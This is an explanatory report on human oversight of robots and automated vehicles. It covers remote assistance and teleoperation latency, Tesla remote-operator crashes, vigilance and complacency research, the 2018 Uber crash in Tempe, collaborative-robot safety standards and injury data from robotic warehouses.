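The long distance does little harm here. Manila is about 3,000 kilometres from Tokyo, which a signal in optical fibre can cover in about 15 milliseconds. More importantly, the arm can hold still while the operator works out what to do, so a delay slows the work but doesn't cause a collision. The operators' work also helps train the software meant to replace them, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*. Telexistence is now developing humanoids with Seven-Eleven. If those robots move among customers, holding still won't prevent every collision, because a customer can walk into the robot.

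### What seven vehicle companies disclosed

In February 2026, US Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their staff help the vehicles. Markey's office argues that the public therefore can't tell how autonomous the vehicles are.

The answers about latency were incomplete as well:

| Company | Usual one-way latency (milliseconds) | Worst case reported (milliseconds) |
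|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | no figure | no figure |

These figures are hard to compare because companies may differ in whether they count the time for compressing and displaying the pictures. The companies' remote staff generally only give advice, but Tesla told the senator that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so its missing figure matters most.

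Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote assistance staff overseas. They make up half of its remote assistance workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ. It also disputes Waymo's argument that network quality matters more than distance, pointing out that the overseas staff have 100 milliseconds more latency. Both sides are partly right, because a signal needs about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres between the Philippines and San Francisco by fibre, so distance explains perhaps half of the difference.

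The companies replied that their vehicles can reject bad advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The senator's office cites as a counterexample the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The companies' argument is convincing for hazards that the vehicle can detect, such as a pedestrian on an operator's chosen path. It is much weaker when the vehicle requests help because its software can't resolve a situation, since the software then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

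Several companies also said their vehicles stop safely if they can't reach a remote agent in time. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without the agent's help.

### Crashes with a remote operator at the wheel

Federal crash reports include five cases in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026, so the two earliest cases became public only then.

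In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin stopped and would not continue, so the employee on board asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, an unofficial summary, appears to link this crash to a minor injury that required hospital treatment. In January 2026, also in Austin, a remote operator who had taken over to help with navigation hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

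The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when a car that needed help getting out of a dead-end road went onto a grassy slope under remote control and hit a tree stump (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026). The regulator's September data included two more crashes, both in August (Lambert, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, 2026). In Dallas, an operator trying to move a car out from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator hit a rubbish container in an alley at 1 mph. Both cars were empty, and Tesla reported only property damage.

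All five crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit. At 8 or 9 mph, a latency of 300 milliseconds would put the car more than a metre ahead of where the operator's video showed it, so delay may have contributed to the first two crashes. At 0.4 mph, the difference would be five centimetres, so the operator in Dallas more likely misjudged the width of the gap or had to work in a space so narrow that a few centimetres mattered. These are inferences from the speeds, since Tesla has not published its latency or the causes of the crashes.

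Lambert emphasises that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Almost any activity recorded in crash reports would, so the reports cannot be used to tell how many takeovers went well. The September data contained 36 Tesla robotaxi reports, and a later count in AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* put the total at 43. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) still counted five reports with a remote operator in late November.

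Estimating the risk requires knowing how often Tesla's operators take over and how far they drive, which the company doesn't disclose. Even with that data, comparing the operators' crash rate with the software's would be unfair, because operators take over when the software is stuck. A better comparison would be with employees who go to cars stuck in similar situations and drive them out from behind the wheel.

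Waymo told Markey that it has not used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a trained employee clear a lane by moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. The company says it has used this tool only in training, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

### When distance makes a robot safer

Teleoperation improves safety most clearly when it takes a person out of danger, as with the robots at Fukushima. On a public street, the remote operator is just as safe, but passengers and pedestrians can still be hurt, so the safety benefit depends on how well the operator can control the vehicle.

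Speed limits should depend on the free space as well as on the vehicle. With the delays and braking in the example above, a vehicle with two metres of free space ahead can go no faster than about 2.8 mph to stop in time, and one with half a metre no faster than about 0.8 mph. A general limit of 10 mph, which requires 9.5 clear metres, is too high for an alley. Even at low speed, an operator who can't see how close the side of the vehicle is to an obstacle needs extra cameras, distance sensors or a colleague on the spot.

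Researchers disagree about whether remote operators should take over driving in faster traffic. Tener and Lanir want operators to have a steering wheel and pedals as well as commands, and suggest that an operator might take full control to merge at a busy junction. *Introducing ROADS* cites work by Cummings and colleagues, who consider a takeover safe only below 10 mph or after the vehicle has pulled over. The stricter view is more convincing for merging, because the operator has to judge the speed of approaching cars from delayed video and may be unable to stop halfway. The car's software could also choose when to go, with the operator only approving the manoeuvre.

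It helps if the robot's own collision protection stays on while a person steers. But operators often take over because the software has blocked the robot from moving, for example when it calculates that a gap is too narrow. An operator who overrides that block may remove the protection just when it is most useful. A designer can instead let the operator choose the direction while the robot still stops before contact. If the robot can't get through this way, someone can go to the site.

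The connection can also fail completely. A shelf-stocking arm can then stop where it is, which makes it a good candidate for remote control, but a car can't safely stop in a live traffic lane.

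## People who watch a robot and must step in

An operator who steers a robot from a distance usually knows that something is wrong, because the robot has stopped or sent a request for help. Someone monitoring a robot often gets no such signal, and has to notice the error, understand it and act before it causes harm. Few participants in the tunnel study noticed when a robot took a late wrong turn.

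### The time budget

A monitor can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until it is too late to stop

Suppose a delivery robot is moving down a hospital corridor at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, and its sensors miss a glass door 9 metres ahead. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 1.1 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 5.25 seconds. If the person monitoring it takes 1.5 seconds to understand the problem and 0.75 seconds to press a stop button, they have 3 seconds to notice it. Someone monitoring remotely has less time because of latency.

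Three seconds should be enough for someone watching only this robot. But a monitor who looks at six robots in turn, for 4 seconds each, looks away from this one for 20 seconds at a time. They see the danger in time only if they are looking at the robot when it comes within 9 metres of the door, or look back within 3 seconds. That is true for 7 seconds of each 24-second cycle, or 29% of the time.

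| Robots watched in turn | Dangers seen in time at 1.5 m/s | At 0.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 100% |
| 6 | 29% | 56% |

With six robots, halving their speed helps about as much as halving their number. These percentages are upper limits, because they assume that the monitor recognises every danger they look at. A fan-out that works when robots ask for help can therefore be far too high when somebody has to watch them.

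### Why better machines make monitoring harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial control rooms, gave the classic explanation of why human monitors fail in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, and has to take over when the automatic control fails.

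Operators get worse at taking over as the machine improves, because physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of when and how strongly to react. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may therefore handle the process like a beginner. Yet when a takeover becomes necessary, something is probably already wrong, and the operator needs more skill than usual.

The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds can't do that.

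A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. If the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a robot's software might steer against a dragging wheel, so the person watching sees nothing unusual until the robot can no longer hold its course.

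Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She also worried that the plants of her time relied on operators who had gained their skills by running them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Many people who monitor robots now lack them too, because nobody ever ran their robot by hand as a regular job.

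Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies and on experience in plants, so it can't give an error rate for a warehouse. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to *Ironies*, is more optimistic about people. It objects that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. An example of useful variation is a monitor improvising when a robot does something no manual covers. But improvising takes time, and the monitor has to notice the problem first.

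### Experiments on attention

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. She cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, in which people watched a pointer for occasional double jumps. Her conclusion that such monitoring is "humanly impossible" goes too far, since Mackworth's participants still caught most of the jumps after the first half hour. But they missed roughly a quarter, which would be a poor result for someone whose job is to prevent injuries.

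Automation complacency is a separate problem, in which people check a machine less well because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistent were much worse than the others at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very well in both conditions.

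In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed and concluded that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. A company can reduce this competition for attention by giving its monitors no other duties. But Mackworth's participants lost concentration when they had nothing to do except watch, and a bored monitor may look for something else to do.

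Even if someone monitoring a robot notices a failure, they may take longer to deal with it than someone who was doing the task all along. Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), with a navigation task in which a computer program made some or all of the decisions. After the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide. How much control they had kept made a large difference. The researchers thought this was most likely because people who only follow a machine's decisions process the information passively.

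A later experiment suggests that people who must take over when automation fails should keep carrying out the actions themselves. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and computer. While the computer worked normally, they did best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. A company that tests a robot only when it is working normally would therefore choose an arrangement that makes recovery harder.

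These experiments used simulated controls rather than robots. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) studied where people look when they watch robots at work. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of prerecorded video of two household robots, with three camera views per robot, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Afterwards they reviewed some of the moments when their gaze had moved and explained why.

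The researchers counted how often each kind of robot movement drew a participant's gaze from the other robot, and compared this with how much of the time the movement was happening. Precise work with the gripper drew more looks than its share of the time would predict, while driving and standing idle drew fewer. This is worrying because a mobile robot is most likely to run into someone while it is driving. One participant also reported getting bored when a robot was stuck, which is when it may need help.

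People who watched the same type of scene agreed fairly well on which actions drew their attention, but agreement across all twelve participants was modest. *Attune* is meant to help designers adapt robots and screens to individual operators, for example so that one robot does not distract the operator while another does something risky. The study did not test whether this works, and it did not measure missed errors or interventions. Participants also had to talk to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked.

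### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An employee sat at the wheel to monitor the car's software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and camera footage.

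| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
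| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and held back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | – | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | – |
| 0.02 | – | Began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its software had detected her early enough but failed to predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

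Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If the car could still avoid a crash after the pause, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise it would only slow gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber relied on the monitor in such emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the pause began.

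Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted it with emergency braking. Uber switched this off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have done less well on the road.

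The monitor's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. That estimate appears cautious because the investigators subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact, as if the car would keep its full speed while braking. A braking car covers only half the distance it would at full speed, which adds about a second to the time available to react. The monitor looked up about one second before impact, too late by either calculation.

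Nineteen minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert because it was handing back control, and the same monitor took control three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alert even on a trip when she was hardly watching the road. But an alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would have come too late for a three-second response. To give her enough time, the software would have needed to warn her while it was still uncertain about what it had detected.

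#### How Uber arranged the job

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One monitored the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the person at the wheel, who recorded events on a tablet. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's competitor Cruise used two people at the time.

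The monitor had completed at least three weeks of training and 73 automated runs on the route, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times in all. Such a record makes complacency likely, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. This explains why she might look away, but she had also set up her phone before the trip and broken a rule against using it, which the half-hour limit on attention can't explain.

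Uber had a camera pointed at the monitor but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 monitors breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this monitor's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

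The NTSB named the monitor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of monitors and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. Tests had found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which may have impaired her judgement.

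#### The legal outcome

The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the monitor, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only person convicted, although the investigators had also faulted the company. The case has become a standard example in the debate about moral crumple zones.

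### Monitored and driverless vehicles

Many private cars now steer and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. In July 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on this partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. Partial automation has therefore not clearly made driving safer, although these drivers had none of the training that test-car monitors receive.

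In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They reported about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Because the comparison is with human drivers, it doesn't show what would have happened if Waymo had kept monitors in its cars.

The natural comparison would be between the crash rates of robotaxis with and without an employee on board. Tesla used such employees in Austin, but calculating these rates from its crash reports would also require the distance driven with and without an employee. The employee may also sit in the passenger seat, with fewer controls than a driver has.

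Reporting rules make the comparison harder still. US federal rules require companies to report even fairly minor crashes of automated vehicles, but only more serious crashes of cars whose drivers supervise the automation. The roads differ too, because drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, which have few pedestrians, whereas robotaxis have driven mainly on city streets.

Companies also remove monitors only after the software has performed well, and usually start on the roads and in the weather that suit it best. So driverless cars would have fewer crashes than monitored ones even if every monitor prevented some. A company could measure a monitor's effect directly by running the same software on the same routes with and without one, but this would be unethical while the software is still unsafe. A more practical method is to simulate what would have happened without each intervention.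 The results would depend on how accurately the simulation predicts other people's movements, but they would include the crashes that monitors prevented as well as those they missed.

### When a monitor is useful

Monitors are most useful in trials of immature robots. The robot's software may not yet detect its own failures, and an obvious mistake every few minutes keeps the monitor occupied and in practice. As the robot improves, the monitor has less to do and gets worse at the job, often before the robot is reliable enough to work alone. A company should decide in advance how to measure whether monitors still catch errors, because interventions can fall either when the robot makes fewer mistakes or when people miss more of them.

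Slow robots are also easier to monitor, as the corridor example shows. After the crash, Uber reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which gave its monitors more time to step in and shortened the car's stopping distance. Unlike the benefits of training, these do not depend on the monitor's state of mind.

Uber also put a second person back in the car. The NTSB regarded this person as an extra observer and a reminder to the driver of their duties. The driver no longer has the competing task of recording events, which is consistent with the experiments on complacency. No published test shows how many errors a second person catches, and two people who trust the machine may miss the same error.

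Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Vigilance research supports short periods of watching, but two hours is four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Breaks are also unlikely to undo complacency that has built up over weeks of uneventful runs. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. For someone monitoring a robot, this could mean steering it through a difficult doorway every day, which would maintain the skills needed for a takeover but wouldn't help them notice errors sooner.

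Uber's new cameras sounded a chime when the monitor looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Such checks can change behaviour. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month learned to respond to attention reminders before the warnings escalated. But a driver can respond to a reminder and then go back to a distraction, so fewer warnings don't prove better attention. A camera can confirm only that a monitor's eyes point at the road or screen. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem with an older check, in which operators had to write down readings regularly but could do so without noticing what the numbers were.

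Alerts about the robot itself have stronger support, because they let a person respond to requests instead of watching continuously. They have the same limits as the failure detectors described earlier, and people learn to ignore them after too many false alarms. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system itself had failed, since an operator who has relied on it for a long time is unlikely to notice.

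For dangers that develop within a few seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process at all. A car in traffic needs complicated software to respond this way, but an indoor robot can often just stop. An ultrasonic sensor that detects glass would protect the delivery robot in the corridor better than a person who has three seconds to notice the door.

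## Working beside robots: safeguards and injuries

A factory robot arm can reach a worker standing beside it before the worker has time to react. For decades, most factories therefore kept such arms in fenced cells, with a gate that stops the machine when opened. In a collaborative application, people and a moving robot share a workspace, and other safeguards replace the fence. These safeguards have to work even when the person is tired, distracted or facing the other way.

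The main international standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, workpiece and surroundings. The 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots in shared spaces. The revision applies the word "collaborative" to the application rather than the robot, because the same arm can be safe in one installation and dangerous in another.

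### Three ways to share a workspace

Hand guiding suits jobs such as fitting a car door, where the robot's arm carries the weight and the worker steers. The worker holds a handle near the tool and keeps a switch pressed halfway. The arm moves only while the switch stays in that position, so it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard in fright.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the person and the robot apart. Laser scanners or cameras locate people, and the control system slows the robot as someone approaches and stops it before they can touch it. The distance it has to keep is

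Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second. The control system takes 0.1 seconds to detect the worker and start braking, and the arm needs another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
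| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Zr | Possible error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m |
| Sp | Distance the system must keep | 1.85 m |

The 2016 specification assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. The other values are illustrative.

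The robot's own movement accounts for only 0.25 metres of the total. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to 1.45 metres. A scanner near the floor detects legs, so C has to allow for an arm stretched out ahead of them. A sensor that detects the hand itself would help more than slowing the arm, because C could fall almost to zero and the distance to about 1 metre.

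These safeguards do not depend on the worker being alert, but the calculation is based on walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres before the arm stops, 0.56 metres more than the formula allows for.

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but keeps the contact mild. Designers limit the arm's speed and motor force, round off its edges, and make it stop when it detects a collision. The 2016 specification sets limits for each part of the body, based largely on the pressure at which contact becomes painful. A robot may press a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and may briefly knock a hand that is free to move away with up to twice that force. The limit for the face is less than half the limit for a trapped hand. As a result, the arm has to work slowly and usually with light loads. Some installations therefore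 let the arm move fast while nobody is near, and limit its speed and force only when someone approaches.

### Why a safe arm is not enough

A force-limited arm can still injure someone if it is holding a knife. If the arm presses a flat pad of 10 square centimetres against someone's hand with 20 newtons, the pressure is 0.02 newtons per square millimetre. The same force on two centimetres of a blade 0.02 millimetres thick produces 50 newtons per square millimetre, 2,500 times as much. A hot workpiece or sharp-edged sheet metal is also dangerous however gently the arm moves it. Part 2 of the standard therefore requires whoever builds the installation to assess the risks of everything in it together.

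Fixed objects can also make an installation dangerous. In 1984, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) first investigated a death involving a robot. The worker had entered the cell of a die-casting system without shutting off the power. According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), neither he nor his colleagues seemed to recognise that the back of the robot could crush a person against a fixed pole in the cell. The investigators also thought the barrier was probably better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry.

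### Deaths and severe injuries

The main American studies of robot accidents report the number of cases but not the risk per worker, because nobody recorded how many people worked near robots or for how long.

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national register of deaths at work for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each account to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34, and in 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. The number of deaths changed little between five-year periods, although yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so deaths per robot have probably fallen. Layne thinks he missed some cases because the descriptions were short or used other words.

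Less serious accidents show a different pattern in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024), which identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. The study used reports that employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety agency, after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mainly led to finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which led to mostly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs. A scanner that stops a robot when it detects a pair of legs may not protect a finger already beside the gripper.

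The largest set of cases comes from Ohio's state-run insurance for work injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims involving robots. In 85% of them, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the claims, and overexertion, such as straining to load parts, caused 21%. Falls, slips and trips made up 11% of the claims but 30% of the costs. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power. Safeguards that protect workers only from a moving arm will therefore fail to prevent many of these injuries.

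Temporary staff placed in factories account for about 9% of the Ohio claims. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often know the workplace less well and have too little safety training.

The researchers classed 76% of the study's claims as involving collaborative robots, which probably means that the person was working on a task with the robot. The figure doesn't show that force-limited arms built for shared workspaces cause three-quarters of robot injuries. The claims start in 2001, years before such arms became common, and the researchers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences. For more than half of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

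Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards and technology helped. That is plausible, but Ohio also lost many factory jobs in this period, and the pandemic began in the final year. The data also exclude most very large employers, because they insure themselves.

### What brings people inside the fence

People often have to go near a robot when it isn't doing its normal work. Layne's records mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths. They describe the task for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

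A stopped robot may start again as soon as it receives a signal. For example, if an arm has halted because a carton is blocking a light sensor, a worker who pulls the carton out clears the sensor, and the arm resumes its cycle with the worker next to it. Layne describes the death of a man who was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes*, an analysis of 303 accident reports, found that unexpected activation accounted for more than 60% of accidents.

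The established protection is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power before entering the robot's cell and puts a personal lock on the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. This takes time. If lockout and restart take five minutes and clearing a jam takes 30 seconds, ten jams a shift take 55 minutes with lockout and five minutes without it, so a worker with a production target has a strong reason to skip the lock. Training alone won't remove that reason, but the worker won't have it if the cause of the jams is fixed. A designer can also put the places that jam within reach from outside the cell, or let a remote helper clear the faults that don't have to be fixed by hand.

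Cutting the power isn't always possible. A technician teaching an arm a new movement needs it to move, and often has to stand close to see whether the gripper lines up. The usual safeguards are a speed limit of 250 millimetres a second and a handheld switch that works like the one for hand guiding. At that speed, the arm takes two seconds to cover half a metre, which normally gives the technician time to let go of the switch or step back.

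### Robots and injury rates across regions

These case counts leave out the injuries that robots prevent. If a worker avoids a back injury because a robot now lifts castings out of a hot machine, no record shows it. Researchers therefore compare places or companies that have more robots with those that have fewer.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, compared American local labour markets and estimated about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher. They also followed individual workers in Germany and found that greater exposure went with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. Suresh and colleagues cite research from developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after companies introduced robots and fell later as safety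 rules took effect.

A region's injury rate can fall even if the people working beside robots are no safer. If a robot replaces ten welders in a dangerous job, the average can improve even though the technician who maintains the robot faces a new danger. Accidents per robot can also mislead. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, calculates in its blog post *Improvements in robot application safety* that accidents per robot fell by 6% to 7% a year in Germany. But if a factory doubles its robots, keeps the same workforce and has as many accidents as before, its accidents per robot halve even though its workers are no safer.

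### Robotic warehouses

Warehouses provide the clearest evidence that robots can reduce one type of injury and increase another. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, robots bring shelves of goods to workers, who used to walk to the shelves. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared these warehouses with Amazon's conventional ones. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Part of the data came from records of more than 150 warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

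George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) classifies injuries that keep people off work, such as broken bones and bad falls, as severe. Non-severe injuries, such as strains and repetitive-motion problems, often lead to lighter duties instead.

Whether total injuries rise depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe ones. In 2020, Amazon's American sites reported about three injuries without lost time for every two with lost time. If a conventional warehouse had that mix, with 100 severe and 150 non-severe injuries, the study's percentages would give 60 severe and about 266 non-severe injuries in a robotic warehouse, raising the total from 250 to about 326. The total would fall only if conventional sites had fewer than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones.

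A company's light-duty policy can also affect the result. Someone with a sprained wrist counts as a severe case if the company sends them home, but as a non-severe one if it gives them a desk job the next day. *Same Day Injury* (2024), by a coalition of unions called the Strategic Organizing Center, reports that more than eight in ten of Amazon's seriously injured workers went straight to light duty. The coalition counts light-duty cases as serious. If robotic sites offered light duty more readily, severe injuries would seem to fall and non-severe ones to rise even if workers got hurt just as often.

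Reclassification would leave the total unchanged, so it can't explain an increase like the one in the example. Other evidence suggests that more people were hurt at robotic sites. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from automated systems, internal Amazon data showed higher injury rates at robotic warehouses than at traditional ones in each of the four years examined. The two kinds of site may still differ in other ways, such as size, goods and staff experience. The study's data also predate many of Amazon's current robots.

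### The pace of work

Robots that bring shelves to workers remove most of the walking, but walking also gave workers a break from reaching and lifting. Carrier Management (2020), citing the news organisation Reveal, reports that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. At those rates, a worker would make up to 3,600 reaches in nine hours instead of about 900, mostly with the same joints.

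Burtch and colleagues found evidence that the faster pace explains at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two or three times as high as at other sites. Repetition burned some out and led others to "zone out". Nobody has verified the individual posts, but they are consistent with the injury figures.

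Injuries also rise when the warehouses are busiest. Around the Prime Day sale in 2019, Amazon recorded more than 10 OSHA-reportable injuries per 100 workers, and almost 45 including minor ones, according to Axios' *Amazon's Prime Day is "major" driver of worker injuries, Senate report finds* (2024). The figures come from the Senate HELP Committee's interim report, *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024), which draws on Amazon's internal data. Companies also hire many inexperienced people at peak times, so pace may not account for the whole increase.

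Better evidence comes from 2020, when Amazon relaxed its production pressure to make room for pandemic precautions and injury rates fell sharply. The company's own researchers studied the fall and recommended easing that pressure permanently, but managers mostly rejected the recommendations because they didn't want to slow production. This is the Senate committee's account, as retold in the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025). The fall is strong support for the effect of pace on injuries, but it isn't a controlled test because the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses too.

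### What Amazon and its critics count

Amazon says its warehouses are becoming much safer, while the union coalition sees little progress. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count and which year they start from.

| Injury rate | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All recordable injuries, worldwide (Amazon) | 2019–2025 | −43% |
| Injuries with lost time, worldwide (Amazon) | 2019–2025 | −70% |
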